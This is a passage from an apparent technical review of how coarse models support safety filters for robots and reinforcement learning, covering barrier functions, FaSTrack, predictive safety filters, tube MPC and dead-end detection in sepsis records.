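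These simulations are slow, so the researchers also trained a neural network to predict the correction. They varied the simulated robot's centre of mass because its true position was uncertain. They also penalised underestimates more than overestimates, since only underestimates can cause false-safe errors.

They tried both versions on ARCHER, a one-legged hopping robot with 16 state variables, using a simple model with two. With the uncorrected filter, the robot violated the safety limit several times while passing through a group of obstacles. With either correction, it stayed within the limit. The version that simulated the robot during the run updated only about 5 times a second, too slowly to follow a single hop. The network ran 100 times a second, and its correction rose while the robot was in the air and couldn't change its velocity, then dropped on landing. One course is too little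 evidence to estimate a failure rate. The safety proof also assumes the exact correction, which neither short simulations nor a trained network can provide.

*Safety-Critical Control via Recurrent Tracking Functions* (Liu and Mallada, 2025) addresses another practical difficulty, which is proving that a tracking controller reduces the error at the required rate. The usual proof needs a measure of the error that falls at every moment, and there is no general method for finding one for machines with fewer actuators than degrees of freedom. A recurrent tracking function may rise for a while. From any starting moment, it only has to be at most e^(−βt) times its starting value at some time t within the next τ seconds. If the error decays exponentially overall, the size of the error meets this condition, so there is no need to construct a special function.

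This makes the theorem easier to apply but does not answer the objection from Compton and colleagues. The rate β must still exceed α, and under a lasting disturbance the theorem again guarantees only an enlarged safe set. Liu and Mallada tested the method on a simulated point moving among two round obstacles, with a calculated β of 2.45. The point stayed safe at α = 0.5 and collided at α = 5. It also collided at α = 1, because it started outside the set that the theorem certifies. At α = 1, each unit of initial velocity error requires 2.2 units of clearance, which is large compared with the obstacles' radius of 0.5. They calculated β for periods when the filter is not intervening, although collisions depend on the periods when it is.

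### Variables that settle by themselves

A designer can leave out some variables, such as brake pressure, because they settle quickly. If a car's braking force builds up with a time constant of 0.05 s, stopping from 20 m/s takes about 1 m more than a model without brake pressure predicts. With a time constant of 0.5 s, it takes over 9 m more.

Di Gregorio, Carnevale and Notarstefano (2026), in *Singular Perturbations for Control Systems Safety*, give conditions under which such omissions are safe. For every slow state and input, the fast variables must have an equilibrium, and they must return to it exponentially if the slow state is held still. The simple model puts the equilibrium in place of the fast variables, and its barrier condition must hold with a margin η to spare:

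ḣ ≥ −αh + η

If the fast variables are fast enough and start close enough to equilibrium, the full system stays safe. The faster they are, the further from equilibrium they can start.

The theorem also covers systems in which the slow and fast parts affect each other. In a robot arm, for instance, motor current moves the joints and the joints' motion can change the current. The researchers tested their method in simulation on a two-joint arm with motor dynamics and on a six-joint industrial arm.

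### A precomputed limit on how far the machine can stray

All these methods need a tracking controller. Many robots come with a closed controller that accepts joystick-like commands, so Cohen and colleagues take the existing controller as fixed and design safe commands for it. *FaSTrack* (Chen, Herbert and colleagues, 2021) computes a tracking controller together with a guaranteed limit on its error.

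FaSTrack plans a path with a simple planning model and uses a more detailed tracking model to represent the machine that has to follow it. Before the machine runs, FaSTrack solves a pursuit game in which the tracking model is the pursuer, the planning model is the evader, and wind and other disturbances push in the most harmful direction within known limits. The solution gives the greatest possible distance between the two models and the control action that keeps the distance within that bound. A related technique in MPC surrounds a planned path with a tube.

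During operation, the planner enlarges every obstacle by the bound and uses the simple planning model to find a path around them. The machine may use any tracking controller while it is well inside the bound, but near the edge it must use the action from the precomputed table. Since the game involves only the distance between the models, the table works for obstacles the machine has not detected before. If the machine cannot stay within a fixed distance of the planning model indefinitely, the method can still give a bound that grows with time.

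In one example, a car model with five variables followed a planning model with three. The bound on the error was 0.065 length units, about the distance covered in two-thirds of a second at the planned speed. Computing it took 23 hours on a grid of about 55 million cells. In simulation with random disturbances, the error stayed below 0.05.

Computing an error bound for a ten-variable quadrotor model was feasible only because its equations split into separate parts of at most four variables. The planner treated the quadrotor as a point that could change velocity instantly, and the bound on the distance between the quadrotor and that point was about 0.9 m. The quadrotor passed three initially unknown obstacles in the worst simulated wind. But enlarging obstacles by 0.9 m can close gaps that the quadrotor could have flown through.

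Engineers still need a detailed model to compute FaSTrack's bound and tracking controller, although the planner never uses it. If the real machine departs from the detailed model by more than the assumed disturbances, the bound no longer holds. The predictive barrier functions also depend on a full simulation, either during operation or to train the network. The method of Molnar, Cosner and colleagues instead lets an engineer raise α gradually from zero and watch how the machine behaves, but tuning the tracking controller may still require the full model.

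### Training a policy without the inner states

*Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems* (Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain, 2026) examines whether a reinforcement-learning policy that is safe on a reduced-order model remains safe on the full system without further training. It covers cascade systems, where inner variables affect outer ones but not the reverse. In a quadrotor, for example, the tilt affects how the position changes, but the position does not directly affect the tilt.

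The reduced model keeps position and velocity and treats tilt as an action that takes effect immediately. The agent learns on this model to keep its probability of failure below δ over a fixed number of steps. On the full machine, the agent sends its chosen tilt as a command to a tracking controller.

Besides the cascade structure, the proof assumes the following:

- If the actual tilt equals the commanded tilt, both models give the same probabilities for the next outer state.
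- The expected tracking error e shrinks by a factor ρ < 1 at each step, and a change in the command adds at most b times the size of that change.
- The expected changes in the command add up to no more than D over the whole run.
- A tilt error of size e changes the probability of any event at the next step by at most κe.
- Both systems start from the same distribution of outer states.

The full machine then stays safe for the whole run with probability at least

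1 − δ − κ(e₀ + bD)/(1 − ρ)

where e₀ is the initial tracking error. The last term adds up how much the tracking errors can change the probabilities over all the steps. A designer can compensate for it by training with a smaller δ.

The guarantee can be very weak. Suppose random gusts change the velocity of the researchers' simulated quadrotor by about 0.1 m/s per step. Near hover, κ is then about 2 per radian. With ρ = 0.5, b = 1 and no initial error, guaranteeing an added failure probability below 10% would limit the tilt command to 1.4 degrees of total change over the entire flight. Less noise makes the guarantee weaker, because a given tilt error then changes the next state's probabilities more. The equations that Rabiei and colleagues list for their simulation contain no noise. Without noise, any tilt error, however small, is certain to change the next state, so κ has no finite value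 and the theorem does not apply.

The simulation results were much better than the formula suggests. The quadrotor moved in a vertical plane and had to reach a goal exactly on the boundary of the safe region, so even a small overshoot counted as failure. The researchers combined one trained policy with tracking controllers of different speed and damping, and flew each combination from 100 starting states. Failures occurred only when the controller was both slow (a natural frequency of 5 rad/s or less) and poorly damped (a damping ratio of 0.6 or less), which was also where the tracking error was largest. The other combinations had no failures, although a true failure rate of about 3% could still produce 100 flights without one. The researchers could not isolate the effect of changes in the command, because the policy and the tracking controller influence each other.

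Rabiei and colleagues also argue that safety can be more sensitive to a missing variable than reward is. A small tracking error usually reduces reward only a little, but it can take a path that was safe in the reduced model into unsafe states. Their safety bound depends on the same tracking quality as their earlier bound on lost reward, so their analysis gives no reason to think that poorer tracking is acceptable when judging safety.

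### What has to limit the missing variables

These proofs allow a model to omit variables only if something outside the model limits how those variables behave, since the model has no information about them. The limit may come from a tracking controller with a known rate, a correction from a full simulation, or physics that makes the variables settle quickly. For example, if a drone's motors reach full power and can no longer produce the commanded tilt, the position model still classifies the state as before, but the proof no longer applies.

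Engineers can estimate the limit by recording commanded and actual velocities and measuring the difference, which is far easier than modelling every joint and motor. But a bound fitted to recordings can fail once the agent learns to issue more abrupt commands than those recorded.

The failure set must also depend only on variables that the model keeps. The quadruped's model contains position and heading, so it classifies a robot standing upright the same way as one toppling over with the same position and heading. The model can help prevent collisions, but the walking controller alone must prevent falls.

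## The same model used to optimise a policy

A coarse model with a known error can support a safety check. To find out whether checking safety is easier than optimising a policy with the same model, one can calculate how the error affects the probability of failure and how it affects the reward that a policy earns.

### The same error in both bounds

Suppose the machine responds with some randomness, so the model gives a probability for every possible next state. The total variation distance between the model's probabilities and the real ones is the largest gap between the two probabilities of any single event. If a car skids in 2.5% of cases and the model predicts 2%, the distance is at least 0.005. Let ε now stand for the largest such distance at any step.

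If the model and the real machine run side by side with shared random numbers, they can be made to move from the same state to the same next state with probability at least 1 − ε. The probability that they have separated after t steps is therefore at most tε.

Two runs that stay together for H steps either both fail or both avoid failure. The model's failure probability over H steps is therefore off by at most

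Hε

For the return, which is the total reward, let the agent earn between 0 and 1 at each of H steps. It earns the first reward in the starting state, where the two runs still agree. The expected reward t steps later is off by at most tε, so the return is off by at most

ε(0 + 1 + … + (H − 1)) = εH(H − 1)/2

With H = 20 and ε = 0.005, the failure probability can be off by up to 0.10 and the return by up to 0.95. The return can be as high as 20, so its error is less than 5% of its possible range, compared with 10% for the failure probability, even though the return bound grows with the square of H.

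Optimisation doubles the second figure. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) explains that the model may underrate the best policy and also overrate the one the optimiser picks. The chosen policy can therefore fall short of the best by up to 1.9 out of 20, or 9.5%. The worst-case bounds give safety classification no advantage.

Slightly sharper formulas bound the error in failure probability at 0.095 and the error in return at 0.92, and a small example from Lobel and Parr shows that neither bound can be improved. An agent earns 1 per step in one state and nothing in another, which it can never leave. In reality the agent always stays in the first state, but in the model it moves to the second with probability 0.005 per step. The predicted return is then off by 0.92. If the second state counts as a failure, the predicted failure probability is off by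 0.095, so the same model error reaches both bounds. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that further gains must come from how engineers train models, since the analysis of the return error cannot be tightened further.

Classifying states as safe often requires a smaller ε than optimising a policy does. An operator might accept 5% less reward, but few would accept a 10% chance of a crash. Certifying a failure probability below 1% over 20 steps with this bound requires ε below 0.0005, even if the model predicts no failures.

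*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses the failure bound for a filter in environments with a limited number of states. One version of the method builds its model by counting how often each action led to each next state. The filter uses this model, but the agent learns the task without it. The guarantee requires the agent to try every action in every state a number of times that grows with (H/ε′)², where ε′ is the error allowed in the failure probability. Reducing ε′ from 10% to 1% therefore takes 100 times as much data. In simulation, the method reached the required safety probability in almost all cases, and most of the exceptions were in the larger environments.

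### Errors that a check can ignore

A filter only has to determine whether an action's failure probability is above or below a threshold. If the limit is 20%, it rejects an action whether the model predicts 50% or 60%. If predictions can be off by 10 percentage points, only those between 10% and 30% leave it unclear whether the action is within the limit. When the possible error is larger than the limit, no prediction can confirm that an action is within it. For example, with a limit of 5% and an error of up to 10 points, an action with a predicted risk of zero could have a true risk of 10%.

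If a classifier adds the possible error to the predicted risk, its only remaining mistakes are safe states classified as unsafe. A margin on the safety value has the same effect. An optimiser can similarly subtract the possible error from each predicted return, but it loses reward whenever this makes it reject a good plan.

An advantage that depends less on the threshold comes from where errors matter. Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, gives an exact expression for the return error of a single policy when the rewards are known. *Model-based RL as a Minimalist Approach to Horizon-Free and Second-Order Bounds* (2024) uses a version for a fixed number of steps. Write V̂ for the return that the model predicts from a state onwards. The error is then the sum, over all steps, of the average of

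V̂(real next state) − V̂(predicted next state)

where the average covers the states that the policy visits on the real machine.

For a safety check, V̂ is the predicted probability of failure under the backup policy. Far from the wall, this probability is zero at all nearby distances, so a prediction that is wrong by several metres about the car's position adds nothing to the error. When the task is to stop on a line, V̂ changes with every metre, so the same mistake adds to the error.

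The average also covers only one policy. A filter that tests a proposed action followed by a fixed backup policy needs an accurate model only along that path. Engineers can check the model's accuracy there by running the backup policy from a range of states and comparing the results with the predictions. An optimiser compares many policies, and the argument from Lobel and Parr requires the model to be accurate for the best of them, which nobody knows in advance. Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, assume a bounded error in every state for their proof, but remark that the bound may be needed only in states relevant to safety.

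Small model errors can do less harm when optimising a policy than when classifying states, because returns can vary more smoothly with the state than the failure probability does. Jiang points out that engineers often train a model to make a single prediction with small squared error, which does not guarantee a small total variation distance. If the model always places a deterministic machine 1 mm too far forward, the distance is 1, the largest possible value. The model may still predict returns well, because V̂ may hardly change over a millimetre. The failure probability of a deterministic car, however, jumps from 0 to 1 at the boundary of the safe set. A filter can avoid this jump by using the safety value in metres, with a margin for the accumulated error.

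### Optimisation may need only a ranking

An optimiser does not need exact returns either, only estimates that rank the best action first. The action gap is the difference in value between the best action and the next best. If the model's estimate for each action is off by less than half this gap, the best action still ranks first. For example, if one route takes 40 minutes and another takes 60, a navigation model that is wrong by up to 9 minutes about each route still picks the faster one. A larger action gap lets an optimiser tolerate more model error, just as a greater distance from the boundary does for a safety check.

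A small model error can change both which policy is chosen and whether a state is classified as safe, but the consequences differ. If two routes take 40 and 41 minutes, the error can reverse their ranking, but choosing the slower route adds only a minute to the trip. Near the boundary of the safe set, an equally small error can cause an unsafe state to be classified as safe, which can lead to a collision.

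A model can even predict the wrong states and still be good enough for optimisation. The error in Jiang's expression is zero whenever the predicted and real next states have the same value on average. If its rewards are also correct, such a model is value-equivalent for the policies in question. Suppose the car earns reward for speed alone. A model that tracks speed but omits distance can predict the car's return perfectly, but it cannot predict whether the car will hit the wall. One planner that works from camera images has this kind of limitation, since its latent state is good enough for its task but cannot support a safety filter.

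A safety check could also use a model that predicts only the safety value correctly. Value equivalence therefore relaxes the requirements on the model for both policy optimisation and safety checking, although each needs different information.

One common way to train a value-equivalent model, used by the game-playing program MuZero, is to have it predict the rewards that followed a recorded sequence of actions. Jiang shows that this can favour a wrong model even with unlimited data. In driving terms, the counterexample is a road where an obstacle appears at random on the left or the right. A driver who looks before steering always gets past and earns a reward of 1, but the recorded drivers steer at random and earn it half the time.

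The true model also puts the obstacle on a random side, so it predicts the wrong reward half the time and has a mean squared error of 1/2. A wrong model that predicts a reward of 1/2 for either turn has an error of only 1/4, so training selects it. This model then predicts a 50% chance of a crash for the driver who looks first, which in this case is a false alarm. Jiang also shows that, without any randomness, the method may need an amount of data that grows exponentially with the number of steps.

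### How optimisation finds the model's mistakes

Suppose 100 policies would all earn a reward of 10 on the real machine, and the model's estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 12.5 on average. The optimiser picks the policy with that estimate because of the model's error, but the policy still earns 10. This is model exploitation, in which the search favours policies that lead to states where the model's errors raise their estimates. When the policies differ in real reward, the one the optimiser picks may be much worse than the best.

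*How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) describes a similar concern about reinforcement learning for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when values are learned from patient records. In severely ill patients, common treatments have consistently low rewards, while some rare treatments have high but noisy estimates. A policy that picks the highest estimate may therefore recommend a dangerous treatment.

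A filter that searches for any safe plan also has this problem. If it compares 100 plans, the highest predicted safety value is probably partly due to a model error. The exact safety equation has the same weakness because it assumes the best action at every step. Robust reachability counters this by also assuming the most harmful model error within a bound, provided that the bound is correct. A filter that simulates one fixed backup policy avoids the problem in its own calculation because it does not choose among plans.

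Even with a fixed backup policy, a learning agent can find states that the filter misclassifies. At 20 m/s, the filter that assumes brakes of 8 m/s² instead of 6 is wrong only between 25 and 33.3 m from the wall, so a test that samples distances evenly up to 200 m would show an error rate of about 4%. But a policy rewarded for speed holds 20 m/s until the filter intervenes, so it passes through that band and hits the wall on every run. Engineers therefore have to test the filter on the states that the trained policy visits to measure how often it will fail in use.

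Goodall and Belardinelli warn in *RECREG* that a policy may get stuck proposing unsafe actions with high rewards if a faulty filter accepts them early in learning. To counter this, they give every rejected action a value of zero, the lowest possible when rewards cannot be negative. As the filter improves and starts rejecting these actions, the policy learns to stop proposing them. This does not address unsafe actions that the filter still accepts.

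### Training a policy to avoid failure without a filter

Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization (SMBPO) uses one learned model both to improve the policy and to teach it to avoid failure. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) changes the reward so that an agent that fails receives −C at every later step. C must be large enough for the best policy to avoid unsafe states as well as failure itself.

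They assume that failure follows within H* steps of entering an unsafe state, whatever the agent does. Let every ordinary reward lie between r_min and r_max. An agent that enters an unsafe state can earn at most r_max for H* steps and then −C forever, which gives a discounted return of at most

[r_max(1 − γ^H*) − Cγ^H*] / (1 − γ)

An agent that stays safe earns at least r_min/(1 − γ). Staying safe is therefore always better if

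C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H* − r_max

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99. For the car with time steps of 0.1 s, an unavoidable collision is at most 34 steps away at speeds up to 20 m/s, so the penalty C only has to exceed 0.41. If failure could take 500 steps, C would have to exceed 151, because discounting reduces the effect of a distant penalty. The model would also have to predict further ahead.

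The formula assumes that the agent knows the dynamics. To allow for model error, Thomas and colleagues have the model predict a set of possible next states that always contains the true one. The agent then values each action by the worst state in the set, much like robust reachability. They prove that the agent's chosen action is safe whenever at least one action has a worst-case value of r_min/(1 − γ) or more. When data are scarce, the set may have to be so large that no action meets this condition, in which case the theorem gives no guarantee.

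The algorithm Thomas and colleagues tested departs from this proof. It trains several neural networks on the recorded data and picks one at random for each predicted step. When it updates the policy, it averages the networks' predictions instead of using the worst one. They found that averaging worked better, probably because using the worst prediction was too cautious and hampered exploration.

"Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future" tests SMBPO on four simulated robots. The hopper, ant and humanoid failed if they fell over, and the cheetah failed if its head touched the ground. The algorithm predicted 10 steps ahead from recorded states, and 90% of the samples used to train the policy came from the model. Over five runs per method, SMBPO earned similar or higher rewards than four safe-learning methods that don't use a dynamics model, with far fewer failures. The paper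 shows these results as curves and doesn't give failure counts.

With C set to zero, the same algorithm learned about as quickly but failed more often, which shows that the penalty helped. Raising C reduced failures further but slowed the growth in reward. Thomas and colleagues did not vary the model's accuracy or use the same model in a filter, so the experiment cannot show whether policy optimisation or filtering tolerates more model error. The trained policy also runs without a filter, so nothing blocks an unsafe action that it learned to take because of a model error.

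A penalty is also a poor substitute for a threshold when outcomes are random. If the permitted failure probability is 5%, a filter can accept an action with a 4.9% risk and reject one with a 5.1% risk. A fixed penalty lowers the values of both actions by almost the same amount, so a small difference in reward can make the riskier one look better. Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension to random dynamics that has this problem. They count an action as unsafe if its failure probability is at least p, and define q as the least probability that such an action leads to failure within H steps. Their formula for C requires qγ^H to exceed p, which is impossible because, as they also note, q cannot be greater than p.

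### Identifying treatments to avoid from hospital records

Hospital records show only the outcomes of treatments that doctors chose, and researchers cannot try the others on patients. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) argues that such data are too limited to find the best treatment but may be enough to identify some that doctors should avoid. Its method, Dead-end Discovery, looks for dead ends, which are states from which death is unavoidable whatever the treatment. These are unsafe states, with death as the failure.

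Dead-end Discovery learns value functions directly from the records without rolling out a dynamics model, so its results cannot show how accurate such a model has to be. They are relevant to the broader question of whether avoiding bad actions takes less data than finding the best ones.

The method gives a reward of −1 for death and 0 for everything else, with no discounting. The resulting value Q_D(s, a) lies between −1 and 0. With the sign reversed, it is the lowest achievable probability of death after treatment a in state s, assuming the best possible treatment from then on. If π(s, a) is the probability that a policy chooses this treatment, the rule is

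π(s, a) ≤ 1 + Q_D(s, a)

If a treatment has an 80% probability of leading to death or a dead end, the policy may choose it at most 20% of the time. A second value function, with a reward of +1 for recovery, confirms the warnings.

Fatemi and colleagues argue that avoidance could be easier to learn than the best policy, because every path from a dead end leads to another dead end or to death, so a dead end's value does not depend on what happens elsewhere. If the method stores a separate value for each state and treatment and starts them all at −1, only the values of treatments certain to lead to a dead end or death have to be exact. The others can still be too pessimistic without breaking the rule. They call learning what to avoid an "exponentially smaller problem" than finding the best policy. This advantage depends on accepting false alarms, because the method treats every untried treatment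 as fatal. It also does not carry over automatically to neural networks, which can overestimate values.

For the clinical study, they used neural networks and the records of 19,611 intensive-care patients with sepsis, of whom 1,881 died. The records contained 44 measured variables and 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and drugs that raise blood pressure. One network summarised each patient's history, and two others estimated the values. They tested the method on 2,660 survivors and 282 patients who died, whose records they had not used for training.

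Twenty-four hours before death, the method flagged more than 12% of the treatments given to patients who died, with a false-positive rate of 0.6%. It also classified 2.7% of these patients as already in a dead end 48 hours before death, with a false-positive rate of 0.2%. About a third of the patients who died kept a red flag for more than eight hours, compared with 0.5% of survivors. In a smaller group of 151 patients, survivors and non-survivors had similar estimated values before their first flag, but these values diverged afterwards.

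Because far more patients survived than died, even a low false-positive rate can make a large share of the flags wrong. If the 48-hour percentages apply to the whole test group, the method flagged about eight patients who died and five who lived. In theory, a dead end, where death is certain, has a value of −1, but the researchers set the threshold for a red flag at −0.25 because it gave the best balance of errors. They warn doctors against treating even a red flag as a definite dead end.

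The study was also retrospective, so it cannot show that avoiding a flagged treatment would have saved anyone. Doctors may give the strongest drugs to patients who are already closest to death, which makes those drugs look dangerous. *medR* (2026) describes a related difficulty with learning from survival alone, because a robust patient may survive poor treatment and a very ill one may die despite the best care. Fatemi and colleagues did not test their method on another hospital's records or ask clinicians to review the treatments it advised against.

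*medDreamer* (2025) trains a policy to optimise treatment, using predictions from a world model learned from hospital records. Its score for sepsis was 0.27 with predicted sequences of 10 steps, 0.22 with 30 and 0.24 with 50. The drop at 30 steps could be due to growing prediction errors, but the differences are small and the scores are estimates made by reweighting past cases. They are not comparable with the flag rates in Dead-end Discovery, so comparing the two studies cannot show whether avoidance needs less data than optimising treatment.

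*Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi, 2023) made the warnings more cautious. Its method estimates the full range of outcomes after each treatment and uses the average of the worst ones. It also adds a training penalty that lowers the estimated values of treatments missing from the records, so a treatment is less likely to look safe only because the data are thin.

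On another set of records, from 6,188 sepsis patients, the new version scored 0.79 and the original 0.66. The score is the area under a curve that plots correct flags against false alarms, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Adding only the training penalty to the original raised its score to 0.77, so most of the improvement did not require estimating the full range of outcomes. The new version also raised its first flag about 10 hours earlier on average, but the flags came earlier for both survivors and patients who died.

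## The same model used in model-predictive control

The safety filter closest to MPC is the predictive safety filter, which Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018) describe in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*. It searches for any sequence of actions that brings the machine to safety, rather than testing one fixed backup policy as model predictive shielding does.

### Two problems that differ in one line

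At each step, both controllers plan n actions ahead, starting from the present state x₀:

| | MPC | Predictive safety filter |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise | J(x₀, u₀, …, xₙ), a cost that is high when the plan does the task badly | ‖u₀ − u_task‖, the distance from the action the task policy proposed |
| Dynamics | xᵢ₊₁ = f̂(xᵢ, uᵢ) | the same |
| Limits at every step | xᵢ in X, uᵢ in U | the same |
| End of the plan | xₙ in S | the same |

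X contains the states outside the failure set, and U contains the actions the machine can carry out. S is a terminal safe set, from which a known controller can keep the machine safe indefinitely, such as a standstill for the car. Both controllers carry out only u₀ before planning again.

If the filter finds no plan of n steps, it looks for one of n − 1 steps. With a perfect model, such a plan must exist, because the rest of the previous plan still works. If necessary, the filter keeps shortening the plan until the machine is in S, where the known controller takes over. MPC has a similar guarantee. According to *Safe Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Dynamics and Control* (2025), an MPC controller with a perfect model can stay within its constraints if a plan exists at the start and the designer chooses the cost function properly.

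### What the filter no longer has to predict

The last three rows of the table determine which plans are allowed, and both controllers use the model in the same way for these rows. If a model error makes a plan that would hit the wall look safe, either controller may choose it.

In the earlier example, a filter whose model assumed brakes of 8 m/s² instead of 6 let a car travelling at 20 m/s hit the wall at 10 m/s. An MPC controller with the same model, set to stop the car 2 m from the wall as quickly as possible, starts braking 27 m from the wall, and the car hits it at 8.7 m/s. Replanning cannot prevent either crash, because the brakes are already fully on.

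The filter's advantage comes from the first row. If the car must reach the line using as little fuel as possible, an MPC controller has to predict fuel use at every speed, and errors in that prediction waste fuel on every trip. The filter can use a model that leaves out fuel, but that model must predict stopping distance as accurately as the MPC controller's model does.

Wabersich and Zeilinger argue that designing a filter is generally less complex than designing an optimal policy, because a filter only has to keep the system safe, not control it well. However, their safety proof relies on the constraints alone, so it allows no more model error for a filter than for an MPC controller with the same constraints.

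In one respect, the predictive safety filter may need a more accurate model than MPC does. An MPC cost can include a term that rises near the wall, which keeps the car away from states where a small model error matters. The filter has no such term, so the task policy can drive right up to the predicted boundary.

If a safety filter also has to choose the plan that performs best, its model must predict performance as well as safety, and the filter loses its advantage. For example, *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (2026) includes in its comparison a filter that corrects several proposed plans and carries out the safe one with the highest predicted reward.

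### Tightening the constraints

To allow for model error, designers make the planned path obey stricter limits than the machine itself has to. This is constraint tightening. Errors accumulate along a plan, so the limits shrink further at later steps. In the method that Wabersich and Zeilinger adopt from MPC, the limits i steps ahead shrink by the fraction

s(1 + √ρ + … + (√ρ)ⁱ⁻¹)

Here s is the reduction at the first step. The factor √ρ, which is below 1, describes how much of the gap between the real and planned paths remains after one step of good feedback control. The sum has the same form as the bound on the error in the safety value, with √ρ in place of L. The filter never runs this feedback controller. The proof uses only the controller's existence, which shows that a corrected plan is available when the filter replans.

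One test of the filter used a simulated pendulum that had to swing from hanging (0°) to upright (180°) without passing 185°. The model was a polynomial fitted to data, initially only from around the hanging position. The terminal safe set contained slow movements within 30° of hanging, where the motor could simply switch off. With s = 0.02, ρ = 0.99 and plans of 20 steps, the 185° limit falls to 181.3° one step ahead and to about 118° at step 19, and the plan has to end within about 19° of hanging instead of 30°. With plans of 58 steps or more, these settings would leave no permitted final states.

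With the filter, the policy learned to swing the pendulum up within eight episodes, about 30 seconds of operation, without breaking a limit. The same learning policy broke the limits without the filter. The filter intervened less as the model improved. The theorem guarantees that, for any tightening, the filter can tolerate a small enough model error, but it doesn't give its size. Wabersich and Zeilinger suggest finding a value by simulation, reducing the permitted error until every simulated run stays within the tightened limits. The filter then enforces this value by rejecting plans that pass through states where the model's estimated uncertainty is too high.

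Didier, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Adaptive Model Predictive Safety Certification for Learning-based Control*, name model uncertainty and short planning horizons as the main causes of overcautious interventions. With a horizon of 20 steps of 0.1 s, for example, the car can lose at most 12 m/s, so a filter whose plans must end at a standstill rejects any higher speed, even when no wall is near. A longer plan would solve this but needs more constraint tightening. Didier and colleagues instead enlarge the terminal safe set by adding states from which earlier plans were safe. They also narrow the range of possible model parameters as measurements arrive.

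The designer can also allow for the error by calculating how far the machine can stray from the plan at each step under feedback control. This gives a tube around the planned path, and the whole tube has to stay within the original limits. FaSTrack's precomputed bound is a tube of this kind.

### One model for safety and another for performance

Aswani, Gonzalez and colleagues (2011), in *Provably Safe and Robust Learning-Based Model Predictive Control*, split the work between two models. They start from the view that an approximate model is enough to prove stability but that "optimality requires accurate models". For safety, their controller uses a fixed linear model with a known error bound:

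x̄′ = Ax̄ + Bu, with an error that always lies in a set W

For performance, it adds a learned correction O to the same linear model:

x̃′ = Ax̃ + Bu + O(x̃, u)

The controller applies each candidate sequence of actions to both models. It calculates the cost from the path the learned model predicts, and checks the tightened constraints on the path the linear model predicts. It then chooses the sequence with the lowest cost among those that satisfy the constraints.

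They prove that the machine stays within its limits whatever the learned correction is, as long as a plan exists at the start and the real error stays in W. The correction can come from a neural network, a physical formula or bad data. With enough varied data and a suitable learning method, the controller's actions approach those of an MPC controller that predicts cost with the true dynamics. That controller must still satisfy the tightened constraints, so learning improves performance but never enlarges the set of permitted plans. Fisac and colleagues, by contrast, used new data to enlarge the safe set, at the risk of making it too large.

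Aswani and colleagues give two reasons for leaving the learned model out of the safety check, even though it may be more accurate. It may be badly wrong, and even a bounded correction can add to the worst-case error. Suppose the fixed model of the car assumes a deceleration of 6 m/s² and is off by at most 1 m/s². If the learned correction can be up to 1 m/s² in either direction, it may be in the wrong direction, so a single allowance that covers every case has to be 2 m/s² instead of 1.

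In quadrotor flights, the learned part adjusted the coefficients of the linear model. The quadrotor overshot its targets less and settled sooner than it did under ordinary linear MPC. The researchers also deliberately made the learning algorithm unstable so that it would learn wrong coefficients, and the controller still kept the quadrotor from crashing. This is direct evidence that a fixed coarse model can protect a machine from an inaccurate learned one, though the researchers don't report how many such flights they made.

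Their simulation of a jet engine's compressor comes closer to comparing the two uses of a model. Linear MPC and the two-model controller used the same coarse linear model and error bound for safety, and both stayed within their limits. The two-model controller reached the operating point faster and did as well as an MPC controller that used the true nonlinear equations. The coarse model was good enough for safety, but also using it to predict performance made the controller slower. The result comes from a single starting state, and the researchers calculated most of the error bound from the true equations, which engineers would not have for a real engine they could only model roughly.

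### A tube that depends on the plan

A fixed tube has to be wide enough for the hardest manoeuvre, even when the machine is moving slowly. *Dynamic Tube MPC* (Compton, Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues, 2024) lets the tube's width vary for ARCHER, the hopping robot from the tests of predictive barrier functions. The planner again treats the robot as a point with a commanded velocity. A neural network predicts how far the real robot will stray from each plan, and the planner chooses velocities that keep the resulting tube clear of obstacles. The planner can therefore narrow the tube by slowing the robot down.

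The researchers trained the network to predict a tube that would contain the robot 90% of the time, using 409,600 simulated runs of 20 s each and again varying the robot's centre of mass. The network also receives the most recent tracking errors, because two hops can have the same current error while one error is growing and the other is shrinking, and the planning model has no variable that distinguishes them. In simulation, including up to about 25 past errors noticeably narrowed the predicted tubes, and including more helped little.

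They compared three planners in a simulated narrow gap. All three used the same point model and aimed for the same 90% coverage:

| Tube | Speed limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.2 m/s | The planner could not reach the goal |
| Fixed | 0.04 m/s | Reached the goal in about 40 s |
| Dynamic | 0.2 m/s | Reached the goal in about 20 s |

With the dynamic tube, the robot travelled fast in the open and slowed to about the cautious planner's speed between the obstacles. The model was equally coarse in all three cases, so describing its error better was enough to make the task possible and then to halve the time it took.

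On the physical robot, the planner ran ten times a second and guided ARCHER through tight gaps between obstacles without a collision. Compton and colleagues show two of these trials and give no failure rate. A 90% tube allows the robot to be outside it one time in ten, so it cannot support a worst-case proof. The 90% figure comes from training on random commands. The researchers designed these commands to resemble the planner's, and they name the remaining difference as the method's main limitation.

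### A vehicle slower than its model

Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros (2026), in *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics*, choose the amount of tightening from observed errors. Their method has four steps:

1. Generate plans for a set of practice problems with the inaccurate model.
2. Carry out the plans on the real system and record, for each problem, the largest distance between the real and predicted paths.
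3. For a 90% target, take a distance that about 90% of the practice problems stay within, with a small correction for the limited sample.
4. Enlarge every obstacle and shrink the goal by that distance, then plan with the inaccurate model as before.

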